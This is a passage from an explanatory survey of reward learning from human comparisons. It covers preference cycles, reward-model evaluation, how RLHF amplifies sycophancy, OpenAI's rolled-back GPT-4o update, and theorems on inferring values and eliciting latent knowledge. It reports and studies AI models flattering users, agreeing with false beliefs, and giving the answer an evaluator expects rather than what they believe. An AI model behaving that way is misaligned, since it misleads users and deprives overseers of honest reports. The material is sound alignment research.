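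Voters with different tastes could easily produce the same cycles without making any mistakes. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points to the Condorcet paradox, in which combining several people's preferences leaves no overall winner. If one voter ranks three models ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

A two-way split among users is enough to make votes fail the cycle test, even when every user has a clear ranking and reports it accurately. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse, so every pair splits 60 to 40. But under the Bradley–Terry model, if a beats b at 60% and b beats c at 60%, a must beat c at 69%.

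Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population, whose ten groups have more varied rankings but together produce the same pairwise results. A developer who saw only the win rates couldn't tell whether 40% of users hated the winning model.

Xing concedes the point about aggregation, and says the cycles are consistent with unequal attention but could have other causes. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the two explanations as one problem, which they call hidden context. The term covers anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, including who the annotator was, which instructions she had, and whether she was thinking clearly. This is a sensible way to predict what the fitted model will do. It is less useful for deciding what the model should do, because a developer would want to respect a difference in taste but correct a lapse of attention.

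A larger study further complicates the attention explanation. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether voters judge closely related models differently from unrelated ones. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied it would win 60.3%. Overall, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, compared with 1.26 times for different sizes of one model and 1.12 times for other models from the same lab.

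Bakshi and colleagues think limited attention should have the opposite effect, since near-copies should be hard to tell apart and votes between them indecisive. To explain the result, they suggest that voters comparing near-copies focus on the few details that differ. Attention in Xing's formula would then be higher for similar outputs, as in the example of the garbled essay. Related models also tied more often (44% of votes for versions of one model, against 35% for unrelated models), so some of the expected indecision may have been recorded as ties. Bakshi and colleagues also can't rule out differences in taste.

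Multipliers of this size would rarely reverse a ranking. Suppose attention is 1.37 times as high for B against C as for the other two pairs. By the condition above, the fit then ranks B above A only if the true gap between A and B is less than about an eighth of the gap between B and C. In Xing's example, attention for B against C had to be five times as high as for one of the other pairs and ten times as high as for the other. Differences that large seem possible when one flaw is glaring and another takes an hour to find, but the Arena votes don't show that they occur.

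It is also uncertain how far Arena results apply to reward models. Arena gives each model one score across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt, so cycles caused by mixing prompts may not carry over. Bakshi and colleagues studied human comparisons of summaries, in which both outputs answer the same request. Log-odds were 1.17 times as large as expected when both summaries came from the same policy, but the effect did not appear in the training portion alone, and they regard the matter as unresolved.

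For now, absorbed defaults seem to be a bigger problem than cycles. Cycles are detectable in the data, and the ones found so far are small, whereas a default that attaches to each output is hidden and its effect can be as large as the annotators' preference for it.

### What held-out accuracy misses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the output people chose in comparisons not used for training. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models, one public and one proprietary, on Arena prompts with a clear human winner. Depending on the subject, the public model picked the winner 57% to 71% of the time and the proprietary model 72% to 88%.

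Held-out accuracy is a reasonable test of whether a reward model predicts choices, but it cannot reveal an error that the held-out choices share. In the first section's example, a bias towards length meant that the better output, A, won only 38% of comparisons. A reward model that has learned this bias scores B higher and correctly predicts 62% of held-out choices. If another model had somehow learned the intended preference, it would score A higher and predict only 38% correctly. A developer choosing between them by held-out accuracy would pick the biased model.

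Held-out accuracy is better at detecting errors that come from a poor fit. In Xing's three-output example, the majorities are correct but the model fits the choices poorly, so the fitted ranking agrees with 63% of choices and the true ranking with 69%. An accuracy of 63% wouldn't by itself give a developer reason to look for a problem, since annotators often disagree with one another. Comparing predicted with observed win rates would be more informative, because the fitted model gives A a 47% chance of beating B, while A wins 60% of the time.

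The same limitation affects any evaluation that treats human choices as the right answer. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test for language models that judge in place of annotators. It says that a bias shared by people and the model is a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations.

A developer can learn more by dividing the held-out pairs into groups and measuring accuracy on each. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) selected pairs from Arena votes in which style favored one output and the voter chose the other. Five reward models agreed with the voter in only 20% to 51% of these pairs. Overall accuracy would hide this weakness if most pairs have no such conflict.

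Part of the shortfall probably comes from how Liu and colleagues selected the pairs. If most voters like a certain style, selecting the votes that went against it also selects stray clicks and minority tastes, and a model that correctly predicted the majority would do badly on those votes. The test can also detect a reward model's reliance on style only where voters did not rely on it, because pairs where style misled the voters never enter the test set.

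High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In a synthetic setting, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it.

Finding a shared error requires an answer key that doesn't come from annotators' preferences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers to test five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. The study added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers without changing their content. Adding the phrase to correct answers cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to score the one without the phrase higher, even though hedging a wrong answer is more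 honest than stating it with confidence.

These tests don't establish where the penalty came from. It resembles people's preference for assertive answers, but the language model on which the reward model was built may also have contributed. Fein and colleagues did find a likely cause for one other bias. An older reward model favoured long solutions to school mathematics problems, as one might expect given annotators' preference for length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, favoured short solutions instead, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

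## Does training on the learned reward make the mistakes worse?

Training a policy on a learned reward can turn a slight bias in annotators' choices into a strong tendency in the policy's answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. Their main case is a user who states a false belief. The model can agree or correct the mistake, and training may make either response more common.

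### How a small reward gap grows

Training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. For each prompt, the policy that does this best has an exact formula:

$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\tau r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a weight, e^(τr), and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators then choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At an optimisation strength of τ = 4, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e² (about 7.4). The odds rise from 0.43 to 3.17, so the trained model agrees 76% of the time.

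A large τ makes the policy more biased than the annotators. If the starting model were equally likely to agree or correct, training at τ = 1 would make it agree 62% of the time, as often as the annotators chose agreement. At τ = 4, it would agree 88% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for any behaviour g, such as agreeing with the user or writing a list:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\tau}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\; e^{\tau r}\big)}{Z}$$

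The covariance is positive if the starting model's answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights than those that don't. Training therefore increases any behaviour that is overrepresented among high-scoring answers, whether or not annotators meant to reward it.

When τ is small, the weight is close to 1 + τr, and the direction depends only on average rewards. If the starting model agrees with probability p, the change in that probability is about

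$$\tau\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where the bars denote mean rewards. Weak training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers have the higher mean reward, and less common if correcting answers do.

When τ is large, the highest rewards matter more than the averages, and the direction can reverse. The last column of the table adapts an example from Shapira and colleagues. Every correcting answer scores 1, while one in a hundred agreeing answers scores 3 and the rest score 0.

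| τ | Policy agrees, if all agreeing answers score 0.5 higher | Policy agrees, if a few agreeing answers score very high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 16% |
| 2 | 54% | 23% |
| 3 | 66% | 64% |
| 4 | 76% | 93% |

A developer who compared average rewards in the second case would find that correction scores much higher, at 1 compared with 0.03, and mild training would seem to confirm this. With stronger training, however, the rare answers that score 3 become the most common.

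Because of the factor p(1 − p), training changes little when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in the correct answer is effectively protected, but this holds only for modest values of τ. With a reward gap of 0.5, training raises a model's rate of agreement from 1% to 7% at τ = 4 and to 36% at τ = 8.

These figures are for a perfectly optimised policy. Real training only approximates that policy, so the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

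### From annotators' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues then ask which choices would give agreeing answers the higher mean reward. They consider mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. Their mixed-pair statistic is the average log-odds by which annotators favour the agreeing answer:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agree} \succ \text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{agree} \succ \text{correct})}\right]$$

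The average covers all mixed pairs of answers that the starting model might write for the prompt x.

If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, B exactly equals the difference in mean reward. A positive B then means that weak training will increase agreement. B can be positive both for a user who asserts a claim and for one who denies it, so agreement can increase even if annotators don't favor one side of a debate.

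Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with correcting answers and still have the lower mean reward, if a few of them almost always lose. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful and beat any correcting answer 60% of the time, while the other 10% are outrageous and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of these comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the tactful answers and −4.60 for the outrageous ones, for a weighted average of −0.09. Weak training would therefore make agreement slightly less common.

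That is not very reassuring in practice, because the effect reverses in this example once τ exceeds about 0.1. Training soon removes the outrageous answers, and then only the tactful ones matter. By τ = 4, the model agrees 66% of the time, up from 30% at the start.

When the choices don't have the Bradley–Terry form, the agreeing answers may have a lower mean reward even if B is positive. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the agreeing answers' mean reward is lower by 0.07. The case is extreme because the log-odds around one loop of three answers sum to about 7 instead of zero. The cycles in Arena votes are much smaller.

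They also prove a guarantee for imperfect fits. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted win rates on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. The reward favours agreement whenever

$$B > \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With an average error of 3 percentage points and win rates between 10% and 90%, B must exceed 0.33 for the theorem to guarantee that the bias tilts the reward. The overall preference for agreeable outputs in HH-RLHF corresponds to a gap of about 0.36, so a bias of realistic size would barely exceed this threshold. A smaller bias might still tilt the reward.

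Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favour agreement. An agreeing answer may seem kinder, or the annotator may share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. They offer this as a conjecture and don't test it.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested the step from reward to behaviour. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, in which the user either suggests an answer or objects to the model's first one. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

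On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher mean score than answers that corrected the user. Correcting answers scored higher on the rest. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and was slightly larger when the user objected to an answer than when the user suggested one.

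The instruction to support the user probably also made answers sound more encouraging. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured tilt could be a preference for tone.

They next used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but a larger N has much the same effect as a larger τ. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward was tilted towards agreement, and less often on the others. The tilt predicted this pattern in ordinary answers even though the researchers had measured it on answers that a different model wrote to order.

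The same model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it. This is weaker evidence, since it comes from one pair of models and the measured rewards were higher for correcting the user on most prompts.

None of these tests measured annotators. A reward model could score agreement more highly because annotators favoured it, because of the language model it was built on, or because it generalises badly to unusual prompts. The claim that biased choices caused the higher scores rests on the theorems and on separate evidence that people somewhat favour agreement.

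Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test of how the reward affects behaviour. They trained a small Llama model on scores from a language model judge and varied only the judge's grading instructions. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

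### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

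The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

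The episode fits the part of the theory about how reward affects behaviour, which applies to any reward, but it is not evidence about pairwise comparisons. A thumbs-up rates one answer on its own, so the mixed-pair statistic doesn't apply. OpenAI doesn't say whether its primary signal, which restrained sycophancy, came from comparisons. It also calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no measurements.

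The episode is more informative about testing. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update. It judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and these users seemed to like the new version. Their approval was a poor test for sycophancy, because sycophancy is aimed at winning approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and later said this was the wrong decision.

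### When training reduces an error

The covariance formula also predicts that training makes mistakes rarer if correct answers tend to score higher than mistaken ones, even if annotators sometimes preferred the mistaken ones.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing against the reward model used to train Claude 2 made answers less deferential to users in some tests and more deferential in others. When they used it for best-of-N selection on an earlier Claude model, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, answers became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to tailor feedback to a user's stated tastes. The starting models and prompts differed, which matters because the covariance depends on the answers the starting model tends to write.

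*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports a similar split for another reward model, Starling-RM. Best-of-N selection clearly reduced sycophancy, while reinforcement learning slightly increased it.

Selecting answers with a biased reward can reduce an error but still leave much of it in place. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, then used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of its 4,096 attempts at responding to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal reward that always scored truthful answers higher would have cut this to about 25%.

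Some developers of open models release a copy after each stage of training, so researchers can measure how much sycophancy comes from earlier stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of these models on three sycophancy benchmarks. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four others and left one unchanged. Before that stage, when the models had been trained only on ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy was already at least 92% of what it was afterward.

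When sycophancy appears in training also depends on what researchers measure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models defer to a claim in the prompt even before any training as assistants. The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects mostly appears later, once models learn from example answers. Training on preferences then weakened this tendency in the Tülu 3 family and strengthened it in the OLMo 2 family.

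These results count against the view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They don't settle what effect human comparisons have. Some of the example answers came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so Yang and colleagues can't rule out that it had an indirect influence. In two of the three model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, language models or a fixed rule picked the better answer for the preference data, rather than human annotators.

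Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that preference training can increase sycophancy even when the comparisons don't favour it. During this training, the share of correct answers that OLMo 3 abandoned under pressure rose from 12% to 32%. Yet 5.9% of the chosen answers agreed with a view in the prompt, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

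Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise to the models that wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large model wrote every chosen answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer, and the large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

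The theorems of Shapira and colleagues don't cover this case, because they assume a reward fitted separately to the comparisons on each prompt. Almost none of the OLMo 3 pairs showed a user disputing a correct answer, so the model's behaviour in that situation came from generalising across prompts. A developer who saw the rise and attributed it to a preference for agreement in these comparisons would have been wrong, because they contained no such bias.

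## Can comparison data alone separate a mistake from a value?

Suppose annotators usually choose the longer of two answers. They may want the extra detail, or length may lead them to depart from the standard they mean to apply. A developer who sees the habit as a mistake will train the policy to write less, while one who sees it as a value will let the policy write more. Collecting more choices doesn't show which developer is right, even in a simple model with only one unknown number.

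### A bias that all annotators share

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator a personal bias towards outputs with a particular attribute, such as length. Their method is a version of direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Let δ be 1 for outputs with the attribute and 0 for the rest, and let θₖ be annotator k's bias. Her log-odds of choosing A over B are

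$$r_A - r_B + \theta_k(\delta_A - \delta_B)$$

Now add a constant c to the reward of every output with the attribute, and subtract c from every annotator's bias. The log-odds become

$$(r_A + c\,\delta_A) - (r_B + c\,\delta_B) + (\theta_k - c)(\delta_A - \delta_B) = r_A - r_B + \theta_k(\delta_A - \delta_B)$$

The terms in c cancel, so every choice probability stays the same. We can illustrate this with the first section's example, in which B is longer than A, and three annotators who differ in how strongly length attracts them.

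| Annotator | Chooses A | Her bias, if length is worth nothing | Her bias, if length is worth 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Beth | 38% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cara | 27% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Two explanations predict the same votes. If length is worth nothing, A is the better output by 0.5 and all three annotators overrate B. If length is worth 1.0, B is better by 0.5, Beth judges correctly, and Ana underrates long answers.

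The votes do determine how much the annotators' biases differ. Cara's bias exceeds Ana's by 1.0 under either explanation, because both judged the same pair of outputs and the reward gap between those outputs is the same for both. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes determine all such differences if a chain of shared comparisons connects all the annotators, with each comparison between an output with the attribute and one without it. But these differences count as bias only because the model gives all annotators the same reward, and they could instead arise because Ana likes shorter answers than Cara does.

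The undetermined constant c has a large effect on training. A trained policy weights each output by e^(τr), so moving c from the annotators' bias into the reward multiplies the odds of a long answer over an otherwise identical short one by e^(τc). With c = 1 and τ = 4, the odds increase by a factor of about 55.

A developer therefore has to choose c by some other rule, which Ferrara and colleagues call an anchor. One anchor keeps the attribute as common as it was in the starting model's outputs. Another sets a target, such as the attribute appearing in half of all outputs. Ordinary preference training also has an anchor, since it assumes that annotators have no bias and so puts everything they share into the reward.

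Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of anchor "a normative decision", which seems right. The starting model may already write too much, and anchoring to it would then preserve the excess length. If readers do want some extra detail, an anchor that removes the annotators' entire preference for length also removes a real preference. The method undoes most of a bias that the researchers introduced themselves, but in that case they already knew which bias to remove.

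### When attention and defaults also vary

Xing allows for more ways to go wrong. In the formula from the section on reward models, the log-odds ℓ of choosing output i over output j are the true reward gap multiplied by the annotator's attention β, plus a default lean η. Pick any rewards v whatsoever, and any levels of attention. Then set the defaults to

$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

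Substituting this into the formula gives back the observed log-odds, so the same choices are compatible with every ranking of the outputs, including the reverse of the correct one.

This isn't surprising, because the formula has more unknowns than observations. Three outputs yield three observed win rates, but the formula has two reward gaps, three levels of attention and three defaults. With a separate default for every pair, it can fit any set of win rates. Ferrara and colleagues' result is more worrying, because their model is much more constrained and still doesn't determine the shared bias.

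Xing's result is more useful for working out what comparisons could reveal with an extra assumption. If there are no defaults, the output that most people choose can't be the worse one, because attention can't be negative, and only the sizes of the gaps between rewards remain unknown. In Xing's earlier example with three outputs, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit the choices, but so do rewards of 100, 1 and 0 with different levels of attention.

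But assuming that there are no defaults means assuming that annotators never lean towards the worse output, which is the point in dispute. Xing adds that neither a larger reward model nor a Bayesian prior (a starting judgment about which rewards are likely) can recover the reward by itself. A prior would favour one explanation, but for a reason the developer had supplied.

### When mistakes can take any form

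Both models above restrict the form that mistakes can take. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), a post by Paul Christiano, who also led the 2017 study of learning from comparisons, considers the more general plan of watching what people do and say, inferring what they want, and acting on it. The problem is "easy" because Christiano assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and data about human behaviour. It is still hard to act better than the people observed, by their own standards, because the learner has to know which of their actions were mistakes.

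Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove theorems about this difficulty. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she values, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, including her biases and slips. Her behaviour is therefore p(R). They assume the learner knows what she would do in every situation and must infer p and R from that.

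An annotator's situation is a prompt with two answers, and her action is to pick one. Suppose an annotator always picks the longer answer and, when both are equally long, picks the more accurate one. Most people would guess that she values accuracy but is biased toward length. The table compares this guess with four other explanations of the same choices.

| What she values | How she chooses | What a policy should write to please her |
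|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Picks the more accurate answer, unless length misleads her | Accurate answers |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Anything |
| Whatever she picks | Always picks what she values most | Long answers |
| The opposite of whatever she picks | Always picks what she values least | Short answers |
| Inaccuracy | Chooses as if she valued accuracy and length misled her | Inaccurate answers |

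Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three explanations degenerate, and each can account for any behaviour. One pairs a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the behaviour. Another assigns a reward of 1 to each action the person takes and 0 to every alternative, and its planner maximises reward. The third reverses the signs of those rewards, and its planner minimises reward.

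The last explanation in the table reverses the first one. For any planner p, define the planner −p as the one that treats a reward R the way p would treat −R. Applied to −R, it does what p does with R:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Every explanation of a person's behaviour therefore has a twin with the opposite values. The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry:

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big) = \sigma\big((-\beta)\,((-r_A) - (-r_B))\big)$$

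An annotator with positive β and reward r makes the same choices as one with negative β and reward −r. Developers are surely right to rule out the second annotator by setting β to 1, but the comparisons don't provide evidence for that choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann also measure the cost of not knowing the reward. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses by comparison with the best policy for the true reward function. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, they show that for any policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible:

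$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

A case with two outputs, A and B, shows where the half comes from. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, from choosing an output worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A policy that always writes A could have a regret of 2, because B might be the better output. A policy that picks between them at random has an average regret of 1 whichever output is better, and no policy can guarantee less. The bound is a worst case over every conceivable reward, so it doesn't predict a real developer's regret.

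### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The explanations in the lower rows of the table look contrived, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule that the simplest explanation that fits is preferred. This rule often makes learning possible despite results of this type. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing being measured.

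If an explanation fits, running its planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The degenerate explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be, because they add only a few lines to that shortest program, such as an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever action it outputs. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their opposite.

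Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for any reasonable programming language. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a believable account of someone's mistakes must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational. When psychologists asked participants about a well-known puzzle about gambles, they gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

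The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the true explanation were as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity wouldn't favor it over them, and an equally simple explanation with the opposite values would still fit the same comparisons.

The reliance on a reasonable language is a more serious weakness, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true explanation and every rival needs an enormous program. For any two languages, the difference in length has an upper limit, but that limit can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages chosen. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the action with the highest reward. They acknowledge that nobody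 has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

This objection shows that the right explanation could be the simplest one in some language, but it doesn't help anyone find that language. A designer who chose a language because it made the true explanation short would already need to know which explanation was true. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that other versions of the razor also fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex does rule them out, but it probably doesn't rule out mixtures that use one degenerate explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

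### How people read one another's goals

People distinguish mistakes from values every day. Someone who sees a man push at a door marked "pull" concludes that he wants to get in, not that he enjoys pushing doors. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues start from the observation that people can infer a goal even from actions that fail to achieve it. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, they present a system they built that also infers goals from imperfect behaviour.

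Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can infer each other's goals from behaviour. But their theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so observers who agree about a person's goals must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. The goal-inference system also relies on such an assumption, since it models people as planning a little, acting and then planning again. Attempts to learn people's biases from their behaviour also need an initial assumption, such as that people are nearly rational.

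So the theorems show that comparisons alone can't reveal people's values, but they give no reason to think those values are unknowable. It is less clear how far the shared assumptions extend. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Most people would agree about the man at the door but might disagree about whether an annotator's preference for long answers is a mistake or a value.

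A reward model built on a language model may inherit some of these assumptions, since it was trained on text in which people discuss one another's mistakes. A capable enough model might recognise an annotator's mistakes, but that alone would not give it a reason to disregard them.

### Why training rewards the evaluator's answer

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model to report something it knows but its developers can't see, such as that someone has tampered with the camera they are watching. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their setup, a model answers a question, an evaluator forms her best guess from what she can observe, and the model earns a reward if its answer matches hers.

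Friedl and colleagues say that an evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, in some training situation, the answer most likely to be true differs from the answer she is most likely to give, given the model's information. They prove that if she makes learnable mistakes, every model that earns the highest possible reward will give the answer it expects from her, even when it believes something else, because the reward depends only on matching her answer.

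Suppose a model is asked whether a program works, and the evaluator wrongly accepts 90% of programs with a certain hidden flaw. For these programs, reporting the flaw is rewarded 10% of the time, while calling the program sound is rewarded 90% of the time. If the evaluator instead erred at random on 10% of all programs, reporting the flaw would be rewarded 90% of the time. Friedl and colleagues draw the same distinction between systematic mistakes and noise. On a yes-or-no question where the model can identify the correct answer with certainty, a bias changes which answer is rewarded more often only if it makes the evaluator wrong more often than right.

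The theorem concerns single answers, but a closely similar result holds for comparisons. If annotators choose between "this program works" and "this program is flawed", a reward model fitted to their choices scores whichever statement more of them chose higher, and strong training pushes the policy towards that statement. The theorem assumes that the answer affects only the reward and that the model is perfectly trained, though real training may stop well before that point.

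Removing the mistakes from the training data isn't a complete solution. Friedl and colleagues prove a second theorem for an evaluator who is always right during training but would be wrong about some later questions. An honest model and a model that predicts the evaluator then behave identically throughout training, so a method that uses only behaviour may produce either one. This is weaker than the first theorem because it shows only that training can produce the model that predicts the evaluator. How likely that is depends on how models generalise, which the theorem doesn't cover.

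### A value that leaves no trace in comparisons

Comparisons can also fail to reveal a value even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who care about how a decision rule behaves across many cases, while each comparison covers only one case.

In the simplest example, a rule allocates two goods, one at a time, between two people, a and b. The developer wants to learn the values of a third person, who cares mostly about equality but gives a little weight to family, and a is her relative. The table uses weights of 0.9 for equality and 0.1 for family.

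| Outcome | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both goods to a | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both goods to b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When she is asked who should get the first good, she doesn't know who will get the second. Equality favours a by 1 if b will get the second good, and b by 1 if a will. These considerations cancel, so her answer depends only on family. The same thing happens when she is asked about the second good. A developer who takes her answers at face value will build a rule that gives both goods to a, for a total of 0.10 when 0.95 was available. The more she cares about equality, the closer this rule comes to being the worst possible one for her.

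Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels in this way on every question, removing it from the person's values changes her choice probabilities at most by rescaling β. The comparisons are therefore compatible with any weight on equality from zero up to, but not including, one, and no method of analysing them alone can narrow that range.

The result depends on how people answer when a question leaves out what they need to know. Flanigan and Si assume that the respondent treats all the possible rules for the other cases alike. If she instead assumed that b would get the second good, her answer would reflect her concern for equality. Exact cancellation is also a special case. Other priorities about the whole rule do affect the answers, but a developer who assumes that each case stands alone can misread them. For example, someone who wants a to get slightly more than half of the goods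 may favour a in every comparison and so seem to want a to get everything.

The same difficulty arises with language models when people care about a pattern across many outputs. A user might want a model that doesn't tell everyone the same joke, or one that presents a range of political views over many conversations. An annotator comparing two answers to one prompt can't express such a preference.

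### What breaks the deadlock

Comparisons with known answers can fix the constant that votes leave open. Suppose a developer pads an answer with repetition and knows that the longer version is no better. Ana, Beth and Cara would choose the padded version 62%, 73% and 82% of the time. Both explanations of their earlier votes predict these figures, but one requires the padded version to be better by 1.0, which is false. The three biases must then be 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

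This works only if the annotators are biased by the same amount when they judge other outputs, where the extra length may add real detail. It also needs items with known answers, which rules out most questions of tone and taste. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem shows that correct feedback on questions people can check doesn't guarantee honest answers to questions they can't.

A developer can also assume that a particular influence is irrelevant to an answer's quality. Nobody thinks that an answer is better because it appeared on the left of the screen, so any effect of position is a mistake. Developers can treat the effect of a signature that suggests the writer's gender or ethnicity, one of the attributes that Ferrara and colleagues consider, in much the same way. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but almost everyone shares them. Length, confidence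 and agreement with the user are harder to rule out, because each sometimes makes an answer better.

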